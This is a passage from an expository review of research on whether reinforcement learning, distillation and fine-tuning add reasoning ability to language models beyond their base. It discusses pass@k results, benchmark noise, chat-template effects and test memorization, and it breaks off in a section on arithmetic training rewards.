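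Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, scored well above its base at every k. They conclude that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, can bring in new ways of reasoning from the teacher. A clean high score is therefore weaker evidence of a good base model, because some of the ability may come from the teacher's pre-training. Judging the base model by such a score requires a model trained without distillation, but even Olmo 3's base model had already trained on reasoning written by stronger models.

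### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model may reach the right answer by bad reasoning or chance. A program that guessed whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would have about a 64% chance of hitting the answer to a given AIME problem at least once in 1,024 tries. Language models do not guess evenly across that range, but a single correct answer among many attempts can still be weak evidence that a model can solve the problem. The estimator does not correct for this at the far end of each curve, where k equals n and one lucky answer is enough to count a problem as solved.

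Yue and colleagues answered this objection by reading the solutions to problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and at least one solution used correct reasoning for 24 of them. The same was true for 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems whose answers the base model could occasionally guess without working. Among the hardest of the remaining problems, they found valid reasoning for 5 of the base model's 6 clear cases and 4 of the trained model's 6. The curves still crossed with the 12 problems removed. They also crossed in programming, where guessing rarely works because a solution has to pass a set of tests.

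These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole result, but they cover few problems and depend on what the reader accepts as correct. One solution that Yue and colleagues give as an example of correct base-model reasoning contains two arithmetic mistakes. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of the listed items. The model adds up the numbers of owners and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so its final answer, 73, is right. A lenient reader could accept the solution because its method is sound, but a reader who checked every step would reject it.

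Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer can change the conclusion. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that count a problem as solved only if both are valid. These studies often show larger gains from reinforcement learning than answer-only scoring does, particularly when the training also rewarded good reasoning. Part of the base model's advantage at large k may therefore come from correct answers reached through faulty reasoning.

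The view also depends on what "can solve" means. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain a correct proof given an astronomical number of attempts, but reply that 128 or 1,024 attempts are feasible. However, someone who doesn't know the answer can't easily find the one correct attempt among 1,024, so for most users a model that succeeds half the time has an ability that the base model lacks.

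### Skills missing from pre-training

Alibaba has not published the pre-training data of its Qwen models, so outsiders cannot tell which skills Qwen2.5 learned in pre-training. Researchers who train small models from scratch can control the pre-training data, and several have tested whether later training makes up for what pre-training left out.

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens and gave them a simple two-step question. The text gives the birth years of three people, then matches three new people to them by shared birth year, without repeating the years. The model must work out the birth year of one of the new people. Nearly every model scored within 5 points of the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years, and the best, the 8-billion-parameter Transformers, reached only about 50%.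 All the models trained on one trillion tokens scored at least 99% on a one-step version, so the question format does not explain the low scores.

Allen-Zhu tested only base models. The claim that post-training would struggle to add the missing skill rests on earlier experiments, chiefly Part 2.2 of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024). That study used artificial arithmetic word problems to test whether a model could learn to correct its own mistakes. Some training solutions contained a wrong step, then a marker for going back, then the right step. The researchers introduced these solutions at different stages of training and tested the models on problems with 23 operations, while the training problems had at most 15.

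| Training | Accuracy on 23-operation problems |
|---|---|
| Pre-training on error-free solutions only | 78.3 |
| The same, then LoRA fine-tuning on corrected mistakes | 59.4 to 78.3 |
| The same, then full training on corrected mistakes for as long as the original pre-training | 88.6 |
| Pre-training on corrected mistakes from the start | 88.3 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small number of added ones. In this experiment it never improved on the starting model, whatever its settings. Full training did add the skill, but it took as many tokens as pre-training had. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a short, light round of fine-tuning can't teach some skills, but not the stronger claim that no training after pre-training can. It also provides little direct evidence about reinforcement learning, which it did not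 include.

Evidence from more ordinary data supports the same conclusion. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by Akter and colleagues that reasoning examples bring benefits in pre-training that saving the same examples for fine-tuning cannot fully recover.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) did test reinforcement learning in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pre-trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 operations, then applied GRPO to problems of various lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. On problems within the pre-training range, GRPO raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which matches what Yue and colleagues found. On longer problems it did raise pass@128, most reliably when the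 GRPO problems took 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the base model had seen. The next section covers other studies that also report that training expanded the range of problems a model can solve, such as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026).

The same team found that pre-training limited which skills reinforcement learning could build on, but that a very small amount of the right data was enough to remove the limit. They put most of the pre-training problems in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, and varied the share in another, such as teachers in schools. The problems in the second setting took only two operations to solve. When these problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skill over to that setting. When they made up 1%, reinforcement learning succeeded even on problems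 with 20 operations.

### How far pre-training predicts the final score

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured the dependence on pre-training in chess, where a program can check every move. They pre-trained models on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, varying the compute for each stage. The results fitted a simple formula:

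R = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

R is the share of puzzles solved in one attempt after reinforcement learning, L is the pre-training loss, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount of that compute. The function f rises as the loss falls. The slope g is the gain in R from each tenfold increase in C, and it was larger for models that had trained on more tokens. At C₀, models with lower pre-training loss almost always had higher final scores, with a rank correlation of 0.99 in absolute value.

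According to the formula, a weak base model can match a strong one on the single-attempt score if the developer pays for enough extra reinforcement learning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weak model is 10 points behind after equal reinforcement learning and that its g is 5 points per tenfold increase. It would need 100 times as much reinforcement learning to catch up. The formula holds only until the curve flattens, which could happen before the weak model catches up.

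By contrast, the number of puzzles that a model could solve in 16 attempts stayed nearly flat during reinforcement learning for all but the smallest models, and spending the same compute on more pre-training often raised it further. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. Whether a model already had the ability to find a move it gave a 3% probability depends on how ability is defined.

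Shen and colleagues found the same link between loss and final score in a one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, using versions saved after 10 to 200 billion tokens. In both cases, the models compared had trained on the same kind of data and differed mainly in scale. Loss has been a fairly good predictor under those conditions before, but the formula may not hold for models trained on different data.

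### How mid-training changed Llama's response to reinforcement learning

Differences in pre-training data can greatly affect the results of reinforcement learning. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with identical reinforcement learning on about 8,000 MATH problems. Qwen improved substantially across the benchmarks. Llama gained little and got worse on GSM8K. It tended to state an answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the length limit.

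The team then mid-trained Llama on 20 billion tokens of mathematical web pages before repeating the reinforcement learning. One collection, MegaMath-Web-Pro, led to significant gains. Another, FineMath-4plus, led to only marginal ones, and the repetition returned. The reinforcement learning was the same in each of these runs, so this is good evidence that whether it works at all can depend on the base model. After longer mid-training, on 220 billion tokens, the best version of Llama matched Qwen2.5-3B after reinforcement learning. By then, however, the team had also changed the prompt and length limits to make reinforcement learning more stable, so mid-training may not explain the whole improvement.

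Ordinary tests of the base model did not always show the improvement from mid-training. Versions of Llama mid-trained on 70 billion and 100 billion tokens scored similarly before reinforcement learning, but the 100-billion-token version did better after it.

The experiment less clearly shows the value of pre-training in the ordinary sense. In the version that matched Qwen, 30% of the last 20 billion tokens of mid-training were long worked solutions, many distilled from DeepSeek models, and 10% were instruction data. Wang and colleagues report that question-and-answer data helped more when it came from sources close to the benchmarks. Another developer could have used much of the same material in supervised fine-tuning and called it post-training.

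### Instruction-tuned models and their bases

Supervised fine-tuning does not depend on the model's own attempts, so the argument about missing rewards does not apply to it. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tested whether it leaves the same limits in place. They instruction-tuned 90 models, based on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and compared them with the base models given solved examples in the prompt. The two sets of results were significantly correlated across a range of language and reasoning tasks. When a task was unlike any in the fine-tuning data and the base models failed it even with examples, the instruction-tuned models failed it too.

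Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pre-training data limits instruction-tuned models in the same way it limits base models, though the fine-tuning data also has some influence. The correlation alone does not establish a limit, because the two sets of scores would still correlate perfectly if fine-tuning added 20 points on every task. The result on unfamiliar tasks is more direct evidence, but it comes from a handful of tasks and from models released in 2023, whose fine-tuning data contained nothing like the long worked solutions that developers now use.

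### Large effects from small amounts of data

The view does not explain why modest changes in fine-tuning data can have large effects. In the Qwen2.5-7B experiment described earlier, fine-tuning on the larger set of clean examples produced more than twice the AIME 2024 score that the smaller set did. How a model trains on the same examples can also matter. In the error-correction study, the model with the smallest LoRA setting scored 59.4 when it learned to reproduce every step, including the mistakes, and 73.0 when the researchers left the mistaken steps out of the training loss.

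Supporters can reply that the base model already had the ability and that some fine-tuning data brought out more of it than other data did. But they could say this about any gain, so the reply has support only if someone measured the base model's pass@k before fine-tuning and found that it could already solve the problems. Developers also can't use the view to predict which examples will work or how many they will need. Without such predictions, a large gap between two models with the same base could reflect either better elicitation or something that one of them learned from its fine-tuning data.

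## The view that post-training adds real ability

A third group of researchers holds that post-training can give a model abilities its base did not have. If the trained model solves problems that the base could not solve in any practical number of attempts, they regard the ability as real, even if the base might have found a solution in a million tries. They therefore consider the high score an accurate measure of the trained model, and take the base's weakness to mean only that the model gained the ability late in training.

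Proponents of this view also make the practical argument that people use the finished model, not its base. This is a good reason to judge a product by its direct scores, if the ability carries over from the benchmark to the customer's work.

People who hold this view can accept Yue and colleagues' finding that base models, given enough attempts, catch up with ordinary RLVR models in mathematics. They doubt that this finding applies to every kind of training and task.

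### Problems the starting model never solved

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* tries to fix the weakness described earlier, that GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. The researchers sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems that a model rarely or never solved. A teacher model wrote worked solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the solutions before running GRPO. They repeated this cycle three times, choosing new problems each time.

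The five models tested have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and at least three of them had already gone through some post-training. The table gives pass@256 averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500.

| Starting model | Before | After ordinary RLVR | After curriculum training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
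| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

Curriculum training raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, there were 538 cases in which the starting version failed to solve a test problem in 256 attempts. The trained versions solved 226 of these. Total failures fell only to 350, so the trained versions must also have failed in 38 cases where the starting versions had succeeded.

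The published figures are not fully consistent. The pass@256 scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the study reports 86. Without that model, there are 173 newly solved problems out of 452, a similar share. Three of the curriculum scores are 10 points lower in a second table in the study, which would reduce the average gain to about 7.8 points.

A bigger worry is that some of the models scored very low before training. In the curriculum study, Qwen3-8B initially solved only 20.3% of MATH-500 in one attempt. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.0% for Qwen3-8B-Base, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. The curriculum study does not state a length limit. A short limit or a mismatch in answer format could explain the low scores, and some of the measured gain in ability would then come from learning to finish or format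 an answer.

The study did not test a model that received the teacher's solutions without GRPO, so it is also hard to credit reinforcement learning with the gain. Li and colleagues note that a few demonstrations can produce strong results only when the skill is already within the base model's reach. If so, a few dozen solutions probably brought out a skill that had not appeared in 256 attempts.

Some evidence does not depend on a teacher. Tu and colleagues describe ProRL, a much longer run of reinforcement learning that limited how far the model could drift from its base and periodically reset the reference point. Its developers reported that the trained model found solutions they could not obtain by sampling from the base, and that it improved most where the base had done worst.

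### Agents that search for information

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that results from mathematics may not apply to agents that use tools. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must look up the film, read the director's name and then search for that name. If it can search only once per attempt, extra attempts help little.

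They therefore measure pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each is limited to T rounds of tool use. The formula is the same as for pass@k, except that c counts the attempts that succeed within T rounds. When T is 0, the two measures are the same. Increasing k shows whether more attempts help, and increasing T shows whether longer searches do.

The team trained two agents from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 questions from HotPotQA, a question-answering dataset. One learned by GRPO, with a reward for the right answer, and the other by supervised fine-tuning on scripted expert searches. The test included 100 "bridge" questions, in which the second search depends on the result of the first, and 100 math problems to be solved without tools. Each agent made 64 attempts at each question, with up to five searches per attempt on the bridge questions.

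| Attempts (k) | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after RL | Bridge, before | Bridge, after RL | Bridge, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 36.3 | 33.5 | 27.4 |
| 4 | 63.5 | 65.4 | 53.5 | 54.1 | 48.9 |
| 16 | 76.2 | 76.8 | 67.5 | 69.0 | 64.1 |
| 64 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 73.0 |

The two agents' mathematics curves end at the same point, but neither agent had practised mathematics, so there was little reason for them to differ. On bridge questions, the agent trained by reinforcement learning starts slightly behind, catches up at about four attempts and leads by 4 points at 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics, where the trained model's lead shrank as the number of attempts grew.

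Zhai and colleagues explain the gain as reweighting, in which reinforcement learning makes the agent more likely to use the existing strategies that tend to produce right answers. The trained agent did not need longer searches, since neither it nor the starting model gained much after two rounds. The starting model could also predict the trained agent's search queries fairly well, with a perplexity of 2.07, compared with 3.08 for the agent's reasoning about the results. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, made the searches less varied. In 64 attempts at a question, the starting model produced an average of 40 different search sequences, the fine-tuned agent 15 and the reinforcement-learning agent 46.

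If post-training only reweights strategies the base model already had, the base model should eventually solve the same questions given more attempts. This explanation fits poorly with the claim that post-training adds new ability.

The 4-point lead is also weak evidence. It comes from five questions gained and one lost. If each of those six changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The lead was 1 point when training was 85% complete. The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is more convincing, though it rests on one training run of each kind. The reinforcement-learning agent solved nine bridge questions that the fine-tuned agent missed, and the reverse happened only once.

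### Why the choice of training problems matters

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about when reinforcement learning can teach step-by-step reasoning. In the paper's task, the model receives the links of two separate chains, each n points long, and a starting point on one of them, and must name the last point of that chain. It can write out intermediate points, but only the final answer earns a reward.

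The theorem concerns a simplified one-layer transformer that starts out slightly biased toward moving forward along a chain. If a fixed share of the training problems start within a few steps of the end, reinforcement learning teaches the model to follow the chain one point at a time, a method that works from any starting point. The training time needed grows with the square of n. If every training problem instead starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes, even after training time that grows exponentially with n.

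An untrained model that starts far from the end of a chain will almost certainly make a random jump along the way, after which it is equally likely to finish on either chain. The reward then carries almost no information about which steps were good. When the model starts near the end, a few correct steps are often enough to earn the reward, and the same steps also work on a longer chain.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the prediction with the 100-million-parameter model and artificial word problems that Zhang, Neubig and Yue had used. The test problems had 20 operations, twice as many as any in pre-training. All versions received 200 steps of GRPO.

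| Operations in the GRPO problems | 20-operation problems solved within 128 attempts |
|---|---|
| 20 only | 43% |
| 17, 18, 19 and 20 | 48% |
| 10, 13, 17 and 20 | 80% |
| 10 to 17 | 79% |
| 10 to 20 | 85% |

The second and third mixtures have the same number of difficulty levels, so variety alone does not explain the difference in their scores. The scoring checks final answers but not the reasoning, and the comparison is between training mixtures rather than between the trained model and its base.

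A second experiment used ordinary pre-trained models and systems of equations whose answer is always 0 or 1. After training only on the hardest systems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 53% in a single attempt, about what guessing would give. After training on mixed difficulties, it scored 96%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 50% to 99% with the same change. Its base model had gained little from reinforcement learning in the OctoThinker experiment before extra mid-training. OctoThinker used very different tasks, but this result shows that a model's failure to improve may come from the choice of training problems rather than from its pre-training.

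The theorem still requires some initial competence, in the form of a slight preference for moving forward, so it describes how training can build a reliable method from a weak tendency.

### Combining skills the model already has

A model might also gain a new ability by combining old ones. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, cites experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned individual functions separately, and reinforcement learning then taught them to apply one function to the result of another. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result, in which reinforcement learning brought no improvement unless the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part problems, even though the model could do each part. With those examples, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts.

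Qu's own experiment suggests why such results differ. Qu taught three small models to rotate a string of five digits and to add three to its first digit. Each model could do either operation alone almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined them, with 64 attempts per problem. After GRPO, two of the models still solved none of the problems. The third, Gemma-3-1B, solved half of them within 64 attempts.

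Gemma's result is less clearly a case of new ability than it appears. Qu examined the training logs and found that, before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. The test on 150 problems had missed these rare successes, which were enough to start the learning.

### What failed attempts can prove

No finite number of failures can prove that a model lacked an ability. If a model fails a problem 256 times in a row, the upper limit on its success rate, with 95% confidence, is

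1 − 0.05^(1/256) ≈ 1.2%

With 64 failures, as in the agent study, the limit is about 4.6%. An agent that solves a question 1% of the time would fail all 64 attempts more than half the time. So the starting model could probably solve some of the questions counted as new abilities, though only rarely.

On easier tests, a base model often solves the problems it first missed when it is given more attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

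Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning does more than make a model's existing answers more frequent. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter base model on its own correct answers, which raised its accuracy on MATH-500 only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Fine-tuning it instead on correct answers from its RLVR-trained version raised accuracy to 74.2%, close to the trained version's 74.8%. The trained version's answers therefore contained something useful that the base model's correct answers lacked. Yet RLVR had not widened the range of problems the model could solve, since pass@256 was about 97% before and after.

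Zhang, Lu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Base solve 120 AIME problems, but inserted the RLVR-trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These replacements affected about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Forcing only the first word of each solution to be "Alright" raised accuracy to 13.2%, about a third of the trained model's gain. That part of the gain looks like elicitation, because the word contains no mathematics.

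The remaining gain is harder to classify. At the same points of disagreement, the base model's first choice gave only 14.7%, so most of the gain came from choices that the base model would not normally make. But the base model wrote the other 96% of each solution, including most of the mathematics. Whether training added ability therefore depends on whether ability includes choosing the right step at the right time or only knowing the steps.

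### Distillation

In distillation, the teacher already has the ability, but it is hard to tell how much of it the student acquires. An early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023), fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and found that they copied its style more than its ability. People rated the models' answers highly, but targeted tests showed little improvement on tasks that the training answers did not cover.

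Distillation became more successful after January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 and several smaller models fine-tuned on about 800,000 of R1's responses. These responses include long worked reasoning, so a smaller model can imitate the method as well as the answer. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) reports that, for small models, this kind of distillation is cheaper and notably more effective than reinforcement learning.

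Kim and colleagues compared DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model with its base, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. On AIME 2025, pass@256 was 70.0% for the distilled model and 56.7% for the base, a difference of four problems out of 30. Giving the base model 512 attempts did not raise its score. The contest took place after DeepSeek released the distilled model, so leaked questions cannot explain the gain, although practice on similar problems could.

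They then tried to separate the teacher's way of reasoning from its knowledge. They fine-tuned the same base on solutions by another strong model, QwQ-32B, using only questions that the base had already answered correctly at least once in 256 attempts. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the base caught up at large k, as it does with RLVR. Of the 18 test questions that the base had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts, the newly distilled model never solved 7, while DeepSeek's model never solved 2.

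Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a model can solve only when it adds new knowledge. But their comparison does not isolate the effect of knowledge. DeepSeek's model had a different teacher and was trained on 800,000 responses, while theirs was trained on at most 30,000. DeepSeek's model may also have been trained on harder questions.

These results may mean that a student model acquires some of its teacher's ability, including ability that its own pre-training did not supply. The extra AIME problems support this reading, as does the lead that distilled models keep when every model gets the same preparation, which a later section examines. If it is correct, a weak base model with a strong teacher could become strong at mathematics, and its score would be accurate.

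Alternatively, the student may acquire a narrow skill that suits the benchmarks. Tu and colleagues compared R1-distilled models with the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 on factual questions.

| Qwen2.5 version | Questions left unanswered | Accuracy on questions both versions attempted |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, instruction-tuned | 1,136 | 12.5% |
| 14B, R1-distilled | 102 | 10.5% |
| 32B, instruction-tuned | 2,492 | 17.4% |
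| 32B, R1-distilled | 76 | 17.5% |

The distilled models answered far more questions than before, but they were no more accurate on the questions answered both before and after distillation. Their stated confidence also matched their accuracy less well. This resembles the imitation models of 2023, which sounded more capable than they were. But worked solutions to mathematics problems would teach a model few facts, so the result shows that the gain was narrow without showing that the gain in mathematics was false.

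*Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes a test that could help decide between the readings. The student is given part of a correct solution by the teacher, and the test measures how often it can finish the solution. Small models can struggle with solutions from much stronger ones, even when every step is right. A student that copies the teacher's style but cannot continue from the teacher's intermediate steps has probably not learned the method.

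### How far the gains reach

Most of the positive results come from testing models on harder versions of the task they practised. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems, joined so that the second needed the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69%, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78% and 58%.

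*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The trained models could handle more numbers than they had seen in training and formulas with new shapes, which is hard to explain as memorization. They remained unreliable when most of the operations were on the right-hand side of the formula.

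These gains show that training can teach a method that works beyond the training examples, but they do not show that the model reasons better in general. In the agent study, the model solved 84 mathematics problems both before and after it learned to search, gaining three and losing three. Tu and colleagues cite a multi-field analysis which found that reinforcement learning brought broad benefits in mathematics, code and science, while areas with less coverage in pre-training, such as logic and tables, improved when the training included them. A developer could therefore give a model a real ability in the kind of task a benchmark tests while barely improving its other reasoning.

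## What the base model can already do when measured fairly

Claims about what post-training adds depend on comparing a model before and after it. If a tester understates the base model's score, a good base model looks weak and post-training gets credit for ability the model already had. One remedy is to measure the base model more carefully. Researchers also check whether it has memorized the test, or measure how much it improves when trained with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right.

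### How noisy the scores are

Each of AIME's 30 questions is worth about 3.3 points. If a model with true accuracy p takes a test of n questions once, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 50% accuracy on AIME, this is √(0.25/30), or about 9 points. On the 500 questions of MATH-500, it is about 2 points.

The error has two sources. A model samples its answers, so it may solve a question in one run and miss it in the next. The 30 questions are also a small sample of those the contest could have set. Repeating the test reduces only the first kind of error. For example, in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 52.3 on AIME 2024 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points between runs. Averaging ten runs reduces that part of the error to about 2 points, but the choice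 of questions still contributes about 6.6 points (√(9.1² − 6.3²)). The error from the choice of questions matters less when two models answer the same ones, because an easy set raises both scores.

The test setup also affects scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied one setting at a time for nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, shifted scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computing clusters shifted AIME 2024 scores by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several runs. One model scored 22.2 with one testing program and 17.7 with another on the same benchmark. Short limits on answer length lowered scores by cutting models off before they finished.

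### Gains that survived a retest

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models on one standard setup, with sampling settings chosen to suit each model. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Starting point | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
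| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Starting point | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Reinforcement learning | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Starting point | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Reinforcement learning | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Starting point | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| OpenThinker | Fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |

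The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, but the retest found no statistically significant improvement. Among distilled models further trained with reinforcement learning, only DeepScaleR improved reliably across the benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on base models produced significant gains, though they were usually smaller than those from Alibaba's own instruction tuning. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning produced the most reliable gains, which carried over to AIME 2025.

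Oat-Zero gained 7.3 points on AIME 2024 and almost nothing on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret such differences as overfitting during reinforcement learning. Another possible explanation, supported by separate evidence below, is that Qwen's pre-training data contained the 2024 questions.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and compared the base-model scores they reported with Qwen's official figures and those from the retest. Most of the papers had substantially understated the base model's score. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the base model did when properly tested. Some of the official figures come from tests with solved examples in the prompt, which the trained models did not get. Chandak and colleagues argue that a real gain in reasoning should at least beat what a few examples achieve without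 any training. Prabhu also worked on the retest, so the two analyses are not fully independent.

The same problem affects researchers who have no reason to exaggerate the gain. Yue and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B at 34.5 on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning and 76.3 after it. With the retest's score of 64.6 as the baseline, the gain would be about 12 points instead of 42. The higher baseline would strengthen their main conclusion, since the base model would need fewer attempts to match the trained one.

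### The effect of the chat template

Much of the difference between these baselines comes from the prompt. A chat template wraps each question in markers that show who is speaking. A model learns to use these markers in post-training, so the markers can confuse a base model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen models on MATH-500 with and without the official template.

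| Model | Question alone | With the chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6 | 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8 | 72.2 |

Alibaba's post-training of the mathematics model appears to add 31.6 points if both versions use the template, but only 11.4 if neither does. For the general model, the figures are 32.2 and 5.2. If reinforcement learning starts from the base model with the template on, the model can gain more than 20 points just by learning to handle the template's markers.

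Prompting with the question alone is also unfair to some base models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.6 that way, and its instruction-tuned version scored 43.6. Qwen's base models probably do better with bare questions because their pre-training included instruction data. A fair baseline therefore requires trying several prompts, including some with solved examples, and using the one that gives the model its highest score. The tester should choose that prompt using questions outside the test, because choosing it on the test itself would inflate the base model's score.

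### Checking whether the model has memorized the test

A base model can also score well because it has seen the questions. Wu and colleagues checked for this with partial-prompt completion:

1. Cut each benchmark question off after the first 60% of its text.
2. Give the base model only that part, without a template, and have it continue with the most probable token at each step.
3. Count how often the continuation matches the missing 40% exactly.
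4. Let the model keep writing, and count how often it reaches the right answer to a question it has only partly seen.
5. Repeat the test with another model and with questions published too recently to be in the training data.

The comparisons in the last step are needed because some endings are easy to guess. Given the first 80% of each question, Llama-3.1-8B completed 10% of the AIME 2025 questions, even though the exam took place after the model's release. Given the first 60%, no model completed any of them. The table gives the share of questions completed exactly from the first 60%.

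| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first column is hard to explain unless the training data contained MATH-500 questions. A model that was only good at mathematics might guess what a question will ask, but it would rarely produce the exact wording, and when it did, it would do so for new questions as well as old ones.

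The test gives weaker evidence of how much the leak raised the score. Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly, but it may have solved some questions after reconstructing them. Given only 40%, however, it reconstructed 39.2% of the questions exactly and answered 41.2% correctly. If it had solved the reconstructed questions at its normal rate of 72.2%, it would have answered only about 28% correctly. It may therefore have memorized some answers as well as questions, although the questions it memorized could also be easier than average, and it could have reconstructed others in slightly different words.

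### Training on newly generated arithmetic

Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions to test what reinforcement learning does when a model can't rely on memory. Each expression combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, or fractions, squares and cubes made from them, in 1 to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems, holding back 300 of each.

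The answers are long decimals that the model almost never gets exactly right, so they gave partial credit. For an answer a and a correct value b, the reward was essentially

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

If the correct value is 100, an answer of 100.5 earns about 0.75 and an answer of 102 earns 0.49.

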